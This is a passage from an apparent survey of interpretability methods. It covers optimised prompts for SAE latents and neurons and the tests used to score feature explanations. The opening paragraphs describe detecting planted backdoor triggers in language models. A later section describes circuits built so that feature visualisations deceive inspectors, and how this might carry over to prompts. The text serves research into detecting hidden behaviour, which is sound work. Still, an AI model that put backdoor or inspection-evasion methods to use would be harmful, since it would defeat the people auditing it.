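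In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for triggers without needing examples of them. They fine-tune a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then rank other prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. One of their suspect models outputs a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, their method scored 0.78 for ranking prompts related to this trigger first, compared with 0.18 for a random order. Prompts related to the trigger can rank high even if they don't cause the behaviour.

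The method only ranks existing prompts, and the researchers had deliberately included some that were close to the triggers. But the difference between the two models has a gradient, so EPO could use it as a target to construct new prompts. Fine-tuned test models might make this look easier than it is. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes activations so distinctively that simple tools can reveal the subject. The language-switching models, whose developers planted the triggers during pretraining, would probably be a harder test.

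## Why the strongest prompt can misrepresent a feature

Without a planted trigger to check against, researchers must infer what a feature responds to from the strongest prompts they have found. This inference can be wrong even when the search finds the true maximum, because the maximum is a single input and the feature may behave differently on almost all the others.

### Below the maximum

Neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B is polysemantic, but someone who read only its strongest prompts would think it just responds to phrases that introduce an example. The two strongest prompts that Thompson and colleagues print, with activations of 10.2 and 10.1, end in "example," and "(so for example", and even the Spanish "ejemplo" activates the neuron. However, such phrases dominate only at activations above 5, and many other prompts produce activations in the lower half of the neuron's range.

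Even the strongest prompts for neuron 1000 in layer 3 are mixed. They include words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", list markers such as "1:", and the word "depending". EPO reached higher activations than the best corpus example, which was 4.6, but Thompson and colleagues couldn't work out what these words and markers have in common. Neuron 1000 is less likely to mislead people than the "example" neuron, because its mixture is obvious, while the strongest prompts for the "example" neuron are consistent with each other.

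How much this matters depends on how often the weaker activations occur. Suppose that in a million tokens of ordinary text, 50 tokens in phrases about examples give a neuron an activation of 7, and 5,000 unrelated tokens give it an activation of 2. Those 50 tokens make up about 1% of the tokens that activate the neuron and contribute about 3% of its total activation. A description based on the strongest prompts would be correct about them but omit the other 5,000.

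The usual defence is that weak activations may be noise that later layers ignore. Thompson and colleagues mention that some neurons may have a single meaning above a certain threshold. "Responds to examples" would be a fair description of such a neuron if it included the threshold. To find the threshold, a researcher needs passages that activate the neuron at several levels, which are easy to sample from a corpus.

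The different kinds of text that moderately activate a feature are harder to find with a search. If a researcher asks for an activation of 3 instead of the maximum, the search may return a weakened version of the strongest trigger. EPO's Pareto frontier has the same limitation, though its weaker prompts can still be useful. In the run on neuron 5 in layer 27, one prompt ends "I think Jace is the best." and has an activation of −0.11. Replacing the full stop with the fragment "m" raises the activation to 2.27. This pair isolates part of the trigger better than the run's strongest prompt, "selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m". But every prompt from this run with a positive activation ends in "m", so the weaker ones show how the response to one trigger declines, not what else might activate the neuron at that level.

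Thompson and colleagues suggest adapting a technique from image networks that optimises several inputs at once and rewards differences between them. They would particularly like to find prompts that activate the same feature through different computations in earlier layers. In their experiments, prompts varied only because runs from different random starts got stuck in different places.

### Top examples change with the corpus

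Corpus examples can misrepresent a feature too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. They used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 entries of the vector that BERT computes for a special token at the start of each sentence, so each neuron has one activation per sentence.

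They print the top sentences for neuron 221 from three of the corpora:

| Corpus | Number of sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | 58,645 | Events, with the date at the start of the sentence |
| Novels | 198,085 | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who saw only the Quora questions would conclude that this neuron detects questions about songs. Each of the other two corpora suggests a different, equally clear answer.

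To see how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked two annotators to look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were a neuron's top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples and in 14% of the random sets. Across the four corpora, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

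This average may rest on few neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that they annotated 25 neurons, but the counts for the four corpora in their table (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25, so the number seems to refer to sets of sentences. If so, the table includes at most five neurons that they checked on all four corpora. The differences between corpora are still large enough to show convincingly that top examples depend on the corpus, but the 2.5 is only a rough estimate.

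The experiment also included random directions in the same space. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets for these directions, about the same share as for neurons. A clear pattern among top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion:

- The corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences that lie furthest along a given direction are different in each corpus.
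- BERT places similar sentences close together. If one sentence about songs lies far along a direction, others probably do as well, even if the direction has nothing to do with songs in general.
- People see patterns that aren't there. The most generous annotator reported almost three times as many patterns per set as the strictest.

The illusion is connected to the problem of weaker activations. In their paper, the ranges of the ten highest activations from two corpora overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. If a researcher merged two such corpora, the pattern from the weaker one would disappear from the top ten, although the neuron would respond to those sentences as before. A larger corpus can therefore hide a second pattern even though it gives a better estimate of the maximum.

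Bolukbasi and colleagues also found directions that have a consistent meaning, although some later work describes their result as more negative. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), for example, reports their conclusion as being that none of the concepts found in the datasets reflect what individual neurons encode. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, split it into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, this was true of 23% to 30% of the pairs of a neuron and a word. For about 1.6% of pairs, the word's frequency changed in the same direction in all four corpora, compared with about 0.06% expected if the corpora were unrelated. The patterns found in all four corpora mostly involve common words such as "can" and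 "is", so people are unlikely to notice them when reading ten sentences.

The experiment used one model and mainly one layer, though it informally examined two others. Modern collections of top examples come from more varied text than Quora questions, and SAE latents should have clearer meanings than single entries of an activation vector. But the recommendation to test an interpretation on several datasets is easy to follow and applies just as well to latents.

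### Prompts from outside the corpus

An optimised prompt doesn't have to come from any corpus, so it is a natural way to correct this illusion. In an example Graham and colleagues give from ContextBench, the top dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responds mainly to recent celebrities, but EPO and its variants produced higher activations with famous people from the past. The restriction apparently came from the corpus, where recent celebrities are presumably overrepresented.

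A single prompt can refute a description that is too narrow. If a latent responds more strongly to a long-dead film star than to any living one, it can't be a detector of recent celebrities. One would still want to check that the name is what activates the latent, for instance by putting a recent celebrity's name into the same prompt.

Their other example, the latent for the number "1" with the misleading Neuronpedia description, is weaker evidence against relying on corpus examples. A language model wrote that description, and a person who looked at the most strongly activating token in each example might have noticed the "1" without running a search. Graham and colleagues chose both latents as illustrations and don't report how many other latents in their benchmark have misleading examples or descriptions.

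Optimised prompts can also mislead by resembling one another. Thompson and colleagues print twelve prompts from their single run on neuron 3 in layer 17. Eight contain the words "hit on TV, streaming online", and the other four also mention TV or American channels. The twelve prompts probably have a common ancestor, because EPO changes one token at a time and keeps a single prompt at each restart. Their shared theme is therefore much closer to one observation than to twelve. The neuron may respond to television, but showing that would take runs from other starting tokens.

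A single optimisation run, like a single corpus, covers one region of possible texts and yields inputs that look alike, partly because they come from the same region. Starting runs from different prompts is equivalent to testing on several datasets. The fluency penalty can limit the variety of the results because it steers every run towards text to which the model assigns high probability.

A successful search also does not show that the target means anything. The experiments on Pythia-12B found prompts that aligned the residual stream closely with random vectors, which nobody has reason to think are meaningful. This raises a similar concern to the one Cardoso and colleagues have about correlational methods, which can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They present optimisation as a way to avoid such spurious associations. A fairer test would give readers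 unlabelled sets of optimised prompts, some for latents and some for random directions, and ask them to describe what the prompts in each set have in common.

### Interference between features

A search may also raise a feature's activation by exploiting its overlap with other features. A model that represents more properties than it has dimensions can't keep all their directions at right angles. If property $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the activation vector is roughly $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Projecting this vector onto the direction for property $j$ gives

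$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the strength of the property itself. The sum is interference from the other properties in the text, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with $v_j$. For an SAE latent, the encoder's row $w_j$ replaces $v_j$, and the same interference occurs.

On ordinary text, only a few properties are present at once, so the interference is usually small. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that a model can learn a negative bias that suppresses these small values, but only while the total interference stays within limits. A search can select inputs that exceed those limits.

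In an invented example, a latent has a bias of −10. An ordinary passage contains three other properties, each with a strength of 10 and an overlap of 0.1 with the latent's own property. Their total interference is 3, which is too little to overcome the bias, so the latent stays off. A strange prompt that combines thirty such properties produces an interference of 30 and an activation of 20, even though the latent's own property is absent.

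Interference can also exaggerate the response to a genuine trigger. If the latent's own property has a strength of 50, the ordinary passage gives an activation of 43 and the strange prompt gives 70, for an activation ratio of 1.63. The researcher would have found the right trigger, but all of the ratio above 1 would be due to interference from the rest of the prompt. An activation far above the corpus maximum is therefore a reason to look for interference as well as a sign of a good search.

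The idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial inputs once they began to represent more properties than they had dimensions. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested whether interference determines what successful attacks look like. They trained small networks to sort inputs into more classes than the hidden layer had dimensions, and calculated the best attack from the overlaps between the classes. A gradient search found almost the same attacks, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the calculated ones, compared with about zero for random directions. When each class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

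They then repeated the test on image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changed a classifier's answer from truck to car also changed the scores for unrelated classes, such as horse and ship. With ten classes, the correlation between these side effects and the overlaps was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

These experiments show that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues stress that the experiments don't show it is necessary. They also didn't test any language models. Feature visualisation differs from an attack because a prompt search can include the real trigger, which is often the most efficient way to raise the activation. Someone attacking an image classifier has to leave the truck recognisable, so they can't replace it with a real car. The strongest prompts are therefore likely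 to contain the trigger along with some interference, while the weak results of failed searches are likely to consist largely of interference. This fits Cardoso and colleagues' remark that interference matters most at lower activations.

Combined cues such as "ie for example" look similar but are less of a problem. Thompson and colleagues list them as adversarial, but both cues introduce an example, so a reader who sees them together still gets the right idea about the neuron. The reader may, however, overestimate how strongly it responds to ordinary text.

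The published prompts don't show how much combining "i.e." and "for example" adds to the activation. One that ends in "(ie example, if" has an activation of 6.7, while a simpler one that ends in "so for example" reaches 7.3 with about the same fluency. The prompts also begin differently, so we can't tell which part causes the difference. A better test would keep the beginning fixed and compare "i.e.", "for example" and both together.

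A more misleading case comes from published EPO runs on SAE latents in the first version of Gemma. One latent responds when the same token occurs several times, yet one of its strongest prompts contained the fragment "shenan" only once. The researchers suspected that the search had chosen this token because the latent's direction strongly raises the probability that the model will output it. This may work because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score possible next tokens, so a direction that points towards a token's output vector also points towards its embedding. Some of that embedding is still present in the residual stream several layers later, so including the token would increase the dot product with the latent's direction even if the token isn't repeated.

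Those runs maximised a dot product with the latent's direction instead of the latent's actual activation, which probably made the problem worse. Computing the activation with the SAE's encoder, bias and threshold should reveal some of these tokens. Deleting each suspicious token and measuring the activation again would reveal more.

### Sufficient but not necessary

If a prompt strongly activates a feature, its text is sufficient for that activation. This doesn't mean that every part of the text matters, that only this text can activate the feature, or that the feature usually responds to text of this kind.

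Replacing tokens in a prompt shows which ones matter to the activation. For each position, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacement tokens from the gradient shortlist and recorded how far the activation fell with the best and worst replacements. If even the best replacement causes a large drop, the exact token is important. In this test, the layer 2 neuron depended mainly on tokens near the end of the prompt, while the layer 17 neuron depended more on earlier context.

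A token can be necessary within one prompt without being necessary for the feature. If a prompt activates the "example" neuron only through the word "example", replacing that word will switch the neuron off. But "ejemplo" also activates the neuron in a prompt that doesn't contain "example". No list of successful prompts can show that a feature requires a particular token, because another search may find a prompt without it. Researchers can only test whether the token is required by looking for exceptions, for example by rejecting every candidate prompt that contains it and measuring how high the activation still gets.

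A search doesn't measure how often a trigger occurs, so it can't show whether the trigger is typical. Suppose "for example" occurs 100 times in a million tokens and "exmaple" occurs once in ten million. Even if both activate the neuron equally strongly, the correct spelling will activate it a thousand times as often. The misspelling is still useful for learning how the neuron works, because it suggests that the model recognises the word despite the error. But finding out when the neuron will be active in normal use requires real text, sampled in proportion to how often it occurs.

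This evidence doesn't show what the feature does once it is active. A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w_{out}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{out}$ is a fixed, learned vector. The search uses only the computation that leads up to $a$, so two neurons with the same inputs and different output vectors would get the same optimised prompts, even if one made the model more likely to write a number and the other less likely.

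This limits the interpretation of some latents more than others. Cardoso and colleagues found that certain latents seem to raise the probability of particular next words, and that these words don't always appear in the top dataset examples. The inputs to such a latent can look unrelated because their similarity lies in the predicted next word. Looking at which output tokens the latent promotes might therefore help more than reading more prompts. Showing that a feature matters for the model's behaviour requires changing its activation and observing the effect on the output. In the language-switching models described earlier, this kind of test distinguished latents that only detected the trigger from those that helped cause the switch.

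### Visualisations that mislead on purpose

A developer who controls a model can make its visualisations misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed this with image networks. In one example, they built a unit $A$ that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation looks like a doughnut. It combines a feather unit $F$, a doughnut unit $D$ and a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by optimisation. In effect, the circuit computes

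$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max\big(0,\, F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

where $k$ is a large number. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During visualisation, $E$ is 0, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Similar circuits made units display the Mona Lisa. When Geirhos and colleagues manipulated every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

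Their second method needs no classifier. They added an extra term to each unit in one layer of another network and set its threshold so high that the term stayed at zero for natural images. Visualisations usually produce much larger activations than photographs, so they crossed the threshold, and the extra term then dominated the unit's output. All 512 units in the layer had nearly identical visualisations after this change, and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

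Geirhos and colleagues didn't try this on language models, but the first method should transfer easily to prompts from GCG. Gibberish is easy to distinguish from ordinary text, so a developer could build a circuit that behaves differently whenever the input has very high cross-entropy. Prompts from a search that starts with real text and stays fluent would be harder to detect. This is a better argument for fluency than some of those discussed earlier, though it only matters when the developer might want to deceive the person examining the model. The second method depends on a large gap between optimised and natural activations, so it should be less effective on latents for which optimised prompts barely reach the corpus maximum.

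Most researchers study models that nobody has manipulated in this way, so a test that Geirhos and colleagues ran on an unaltered image classifier is more relevant to them. Geirhos and colleagues visualised the units in the classifier's last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and compared how the visualisations and real photographs activated the earlier layers. On their scale, 1 means that a visualisation is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0.

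Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how the network processes natural images. This seems slightly too strong. The tokens of "exmaple" differ from those of "example", so the two probably activate the earliest layers differently, yet the misspelling correctly indicates what the neuron responds to. A difference in early layers is only worrying if it persists in the layers that represent the text's meaning. In the image network, the difference persisted into layers that are supposed to recognise parts of objects, which is harder to dismiss. One could run the same comparison on a language model, using a latent's top dataset examples in place of the photographs.

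They also prove that a function's extremes say very little about the rest of it. Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit $f$ its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. For any rule $D$ that uses this information to predict the unit's activation on other inputs, there is another unit $f'$ with the same extremes for which

$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(x)\big| \ge \frac{f_{max} - f_{min}}{2}$$

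In the worst case, knowing which inputs activate a feature most and least strongly doesn't help predict its activation on other inputs any better than always guessing the midpoint of its activation range, which is never wrong by more than half the range. This result holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones.

The proof concerns the worst input for the worst possible unit, and a researcher usually has more information than two inputs. Someone who knows that "for example", "i.e." and "ejemplo" all activate a neuron can reasonably guess that "for instance" will too. This guess relies on knowledge of language that the theorem doesn't take into account. Running the model once on "for instance" would show whether the guess is right. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend taking ideas from visualisations and confirming them by other means. They suggest checking against dataset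 examples, but warn that a developer can manipulate those as well.

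## Testing whether a prompt shows people what the feature responds to

Cardoso and colleagues asked people to judge optimised prompts directly. Three raters, including one of the researchers, scored prompts for 60 SAE latents. Fifty of these came from the set weighted towards latents that GCG finds hard. The other ten had activation ratios above 1, and the researchers added them to find out whether very strong prompts are also clear. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation of what it responds to, its top dataset examples and three prompts in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency weight of 1, and one from ADAPT. They rated each prompt from 1 to 5:

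| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The prompt looks random or unrelated to the latent |
| 2 | The prompt is in the right general area of meaning, but is otherwise impossible to interpret |
| 3 | The pattern makes sense given the explanation and examples, but not from the prompt alone |
| 4 | The pattern is clear, but differs from the dataset examples, for instance in language or format |
| 5 | The pattern is obvious and closely matches the dataset examples |

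For GCG, prompts with higher activations got better ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. Nearly all the prompts that activated the feature more strongly than the top dataset example were easy to interpret, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations. The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. ADAPT's prompts had the highest average rating. The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

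These results suggest that activation is a useful guide to how clear a prompt is, though a correlation of 0.645 leaves more than half of the variation in ratings unexplained.

### Recognising a pattern and discovering it

The raters knew what each feature responds to before they read the prompts. They had to score whether the pattern is visible from the prompt alone, which is hard to judge after seeing the explanation. For example, one of ADAPT's prompts targets two latents, one for magnets and one for the token "syn". The prompt is "ul magnetism currently ( determinediuminium, syn". Someone who knows the targets will notice "magnetism" and "syn" at once, but someone who doesn't could just as well suspect that the latents respond to brackets, metals or the word "currently".

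Prompts also can't get full marks on this scale if they reveal triggers that a corpus search misses, even though finding such triggers is one of the main reasons to optimise prompts. A prompt that shows a latent responding to a second language can get at most a 4, because it differs from the dataset examples. A prompt that reveals a second, unrelated meaning should get a 1, because it looks unrelated to the explanation. Cardoso and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves because the patterns behind some latents are hard to infer. This probably made the explanations more accurate than automatic ones, but an error in an explanation would still lower the rating of a prompt that exposed it.

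The correlation between activation and rating compares prompts for different latents. If a latent fires on one common word, the search can easily find a prompt that activates it strongly, and the rater can easily see the pattern. Both may be harder for an obscure latent. The correlation could therefore arise even if, for any given latent, prompts that activate it more strongly were no clearer than weaker ones. Adding ten latents with very strong prompts probably raised the correlation further, because correlations tend to be higher in samples with more extreme cases. To test whether raising the activation makes a prompt clearer, raters could compare the strongest and weakest of the six prompts that GCG produced for each latent in the main experiment.

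The significance test for ADAPT's lead seems to treat the three ratings of each prompt as independent. The researchers report a Wilcoxon statistic of 4,459.5, but a signed-rank test on 60 pairs can't give more than 1,830, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 60. The p-value, below $10^{-8}$, is therefore probably too small. ADAPT's lead may well survive a test on the average rating for each latent, which is easy to check because the researchers released their annotation file. Readers could also use the file to test whether ADAPT's prompts get better ratings than GCG's at the same activation, or only because their activations are higher.

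The fluency result is also limited, because a fluency penalty of weight 1 may be too weak to change the prompts much for latents with high activations. Cardoso and colleagues don't report how fluent the penalised prompts were. If they were still mostly gibberish, the study doesn't show whether readable prompts are easier to interpret.

### Forced-choice tests with images

Research on image networks has a stricter test, in which people make a prediction from the visualisation. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine reference images that strongly activated one unit of an image classifier and nine from the opposite extreme of its activations. Participants then predicted which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, would strongly activate the unit. The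 reference images were either synthetic, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection.

People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that people did better with them. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did choosing units whose visualisations looked especially clear.

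In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) then tested the claim that synthetic images isolate what causes an activation. If the photographs that most activate a unit all show dogs, they may not reveal whether it responds to the eyes or the whole face, but a synthetic image should. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square hiding a different part. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more strongly. Fifty people took part in each of five conditions, including one without reference images.

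| Test | No references | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between extreme photographs, first experiment (10 people) | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same test, second experiment (23 people) | – | 72% | 91% |
| The same test with a single reference image | – | 64% | 73% |
| Choosing between two hidden regions | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped people in the second kind of test, but no more than photographs did. The gain over having no references was small, and people could have got 63% right by always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object. Mixing synthetic images and photographs helped no more than using either alone. The two experiments in the first kind of test gave quite different results for synthetic images, 82% and 72%, so neither figure is very precise.

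These results count against feature visualisation as a replacement for real examples, but the tests may favour photographs. The references and the new images both came from ImageNet. If dog faces and dog eyes occur together in the references, they also occur together in the new images, so a participant who is wrong about which one a unit responds to will still usually answer correctly. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units respond to natural images. That is reasonable, but their reply doesn't cover natural images from a different source. The test with hidden regions partly addresses this because it can separate the eyes from the rest of the face, and synthetic images had no advantage in that test either.

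### The same test with text

A forced-choice test for optimised prompts could work as follows:

1. For each latent, collect four optimised prompts from independent runs and four top dataset examples, cut to the same length.
2. Choose pairs of new passages, one that activates the latent and one that doesn't.
3. Show each participant the optimised prompts, the dataset examples, a mixture of the two or nothing, and ask which new passage activates the latent.
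4. Compare the accuracies.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly defines an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy at predicting a model's behaviour with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. If participants got 55% right with no references, 75% with optimised prompts and 85% with dataset examples, the prompts would raise accuracy by 20 percentage points and the examples by 30. The mixture of prompts and examples matters most in practice, because a researcher who has dataset examples wants to know whether optimised prompts add anything.

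The passages that don't activate the latent should be hard to rule out. If a latent fires on "bit" in the sense of a small amount, a random passage is too easy, because it probably doesn't contain the word at all. A passage about the bits in a computer's memory would test whether people had understood the context as well as the word. The new passages should also come from a different corpus than the dataset examples. If the examples come from news and the passages from novels, participants who learn a misleading correlation from the news will lose marks. Optimised prompts have the best chance of beating dataset examples when the corpora differ in this way.

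The test with hidden regions also has a simple counterpart for text. Participants read a passage that activates the latent and say which of two single-word deletions would lower the activation more. They may do fairly well by always choosing the more unusual word, so the study should report the accuracy of that rule alongside theirs.

A study needs about 175 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 82% from 92%, and about 1,100 to distinguish 75% from 80%. Answers about the same latent are not independent, so adding latents is better than asking more people about a few.

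### Scoring an explanation on unseen text

Language models can do a version of this test on many more latents. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, have one model write an explanation of a latent from text that activates it. A second model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active in other text. An older method, simulation, asks the second model to predict the activation at every token. Paulo and colleagues propose quicker methods, including two that only need yes-or-no answers:

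- In detection, the model decides whether a passage activates the latent anywhere.
- In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that using detection and open models gives a saving of about 150 times. Across more than 500 latents, median accuracy was about 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for explanations from other latents or unrelated to the text. Human-written explanations scored about the same as those from the best models.

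To evaluate optimised prompts this way, one would have the explainer model write three explanations, one from the prompts, one from the dataset examples and one from both, and score them on the same unseen passages. The differences in score show how much a language model can learn from the prompts about the latent's behaviour on real text. This method is more practical than using people when there are hundreds of latents to test, but the scores depend on the explainer as well as the prompts. A low score could mean that the prompts are uninformative or that the explainer can't make sense of gibberish.

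The scores can also be misleading. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small. The activating examples are 17-token windows centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token is always the peak. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gets almost every item right without using the explanation. Varying the peak's position within the window would remove this clue. Scoring explanations shuffled between latents would reveal other clues, because a shuffled explanation should do no better than chance.

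Paulo and colleagues mention another weakness: most latents are active on less than 0.1% of tokens, so a random passage rarely contains the latent's usual trigger word. The score then can't show whether the explanation is right about the context in which the word has to appear. A prompt search could help, because it tries thousands of prompts that differ from a strong one by a single token. Some of these barely activate the latent and would make much harder negative examples than random text.

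An explanation can also be tested by writing new texts based on it. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model reads the explanation and writes five texts that should activate the latent and five neutral ones. The researchers take the highest activation in each text and compare the two groups' averages. This needs no corpus, so it would suit a direction that has no dataset examples. For example, a researcher who concludes from an optimised prompt that a direction responds to magnets could quickly check by measuring its activation on five ordinary sentences about magnets.

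### Scoring without an explanation

Writing an explanation adds a step that can go wrong, and some patterns are easier to recognise than to describe. Paulo and Belrose (2025) skip this step in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They show an evaluator five short passages, four of which activate the same latent, and ask which one is the intruder that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents in a small model and found the intruder 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

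Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's scores. People usually did slightly better than the model, so the model was not relying on patterns that people can't see. Cardoso and colleagues suggest combining feature visualisation with automated methods of this kind in future work, citing Paulo and Belrose's study.

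One could show evaluators four prompts optimised for one latent and one optimised for another, and ask them to find the intruder. If they can, the four prompts share a visible pattern. The four must come from separate runs, and sets of prompts optimised for random directions would serve as a control. Adding an optimised prompt to four dataset passages wouldn't work, because anyone could spot the gibberish.

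Success would show that the prompts have something in common, but not that the latent responds to it in real text. To show that, the evaluator has to match the prompts to dataset passages, as in the forced-choice test. It is also uncertain whether a language model could replace people here, because the correlation of 0.85 comes from ordinary text, and a model may find word fragments and mixed scripts much easier to read than people do.

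Paulo and Belrose also tried a faster method, which replaces the evaluator with a small model that measures how similar two passages are. It did only a little better than chance for most activation levels, and its correlation with human scores was 0.48. The small model compares whole passages, and its scores depend little on which token activates the latent. The method would probably do even worse on optimised prompts, where most of the tokens may be irrelevant.

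### Whether similar text activates the feature

If a prompt shows what a latent responds to, other texts with the same property should also activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a latent's sensitivity as the share of such texts that activate it. They give a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, ask for ten new ones of the same kind, and count how many of those activate it. Adding an automatically generated description of the latent to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate it, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

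They applied this to 2,061 latents from an SAE with about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most scored well, but some latents with clear meanings did not. Of the 1,347 latents with the best interpretability scores, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check that the new passages were suitable, they had people compare them with the originals without knowing their source. The raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate their latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

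Ten passages give only a rough estimate of one latent's sensitivity. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less by chance, so many of the 82 may be more sensitive than their scores suggest. Chance can't explain the 23 lowest scores in this way. Tian and colleagues also excluded latents that they couldn't activate reliably with short passages, so the results leave out rare latents and those that need a long context. At this SAE's size, the filter removed 79% of the sample.

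For optimised prompts, the language model would receive the prompts in place of the dataset passages and write ordinary sentences with the same property. Running both versions would help to explain a low score. For example:

| Active with text based on dataset examples | Active with text based on optimised prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Both show a pattern that reliably activates the latent |
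| 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | The prompts rely on interference, or their pattern is hard to see |
| 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The dataset examples suggest the wrong pattern |
| 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | The latent is unreliable, or both sources mislead |

The second row is the most useful because it could expose a prompt that activates the latent strongly for reasons unrelated to the latent's usual meaning. Evaluators should also record how strongly the new texts activate the latent. If the prompt reaches an activation of 60 and the new texts reach 3, the texts may share only a small part of what makes the prompt activate the latent so strongly.

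### Testing at weaker activations

The results of all these tests depend on which activations the researcher samples. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the forced-choice test with photographs on nine image models. For two of the models, they also ran a harder version, in which the images to be judged came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references and also fell sharply with natural ones. The reference images still came from the extremes, so people could not apply what they learned from them to images that were only slightly less extreme.

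People may do better with SAE latents. In the intruder test, human accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations and 65% on average, far above the 20% expected by chance. But the four activating passages in that test had similar activations, so people judging weakly activating passages could learn from other weak ones, whereas participants in the image study had to work from the strongest examples. Optimised prompts also produce activations at the top of the range, so the image study is a better guide to how people might do with them.

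Paulo and colleagues found that the range also affects explanations. One latent in Gemma 2 9B responds to "buffer" and to similar words, such as "buff" and the name "Buffy". An explanation based only on the top examples described the latent as being about buffers and had a detection score of 0.74. One based on a random selection of activating passages included the other words and scored 0.93. For a latent about food, the top examples worked better. They led to a clear explanation that scored 0.89, while a random selection led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

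An explanation based on optimised prompts is likely to have the same strengths and weaknesses as one based on top examples. One could check this by dividing a latent's non-zero activations on a corpus into ten equal groups and testing the explanation on passages from each. Zeros must be excluded because most latents are off more than 99% of the time, so even the 99th percentile over all tokens would usually be zero. If accuracy is high in the top group and close to chance in the others, the prompts describe only the latent's strongest responses. For the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B, accuracy should drop at activations below 5, where most of the text that activates it is of other kinds.

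### Changing the feature and reading the output

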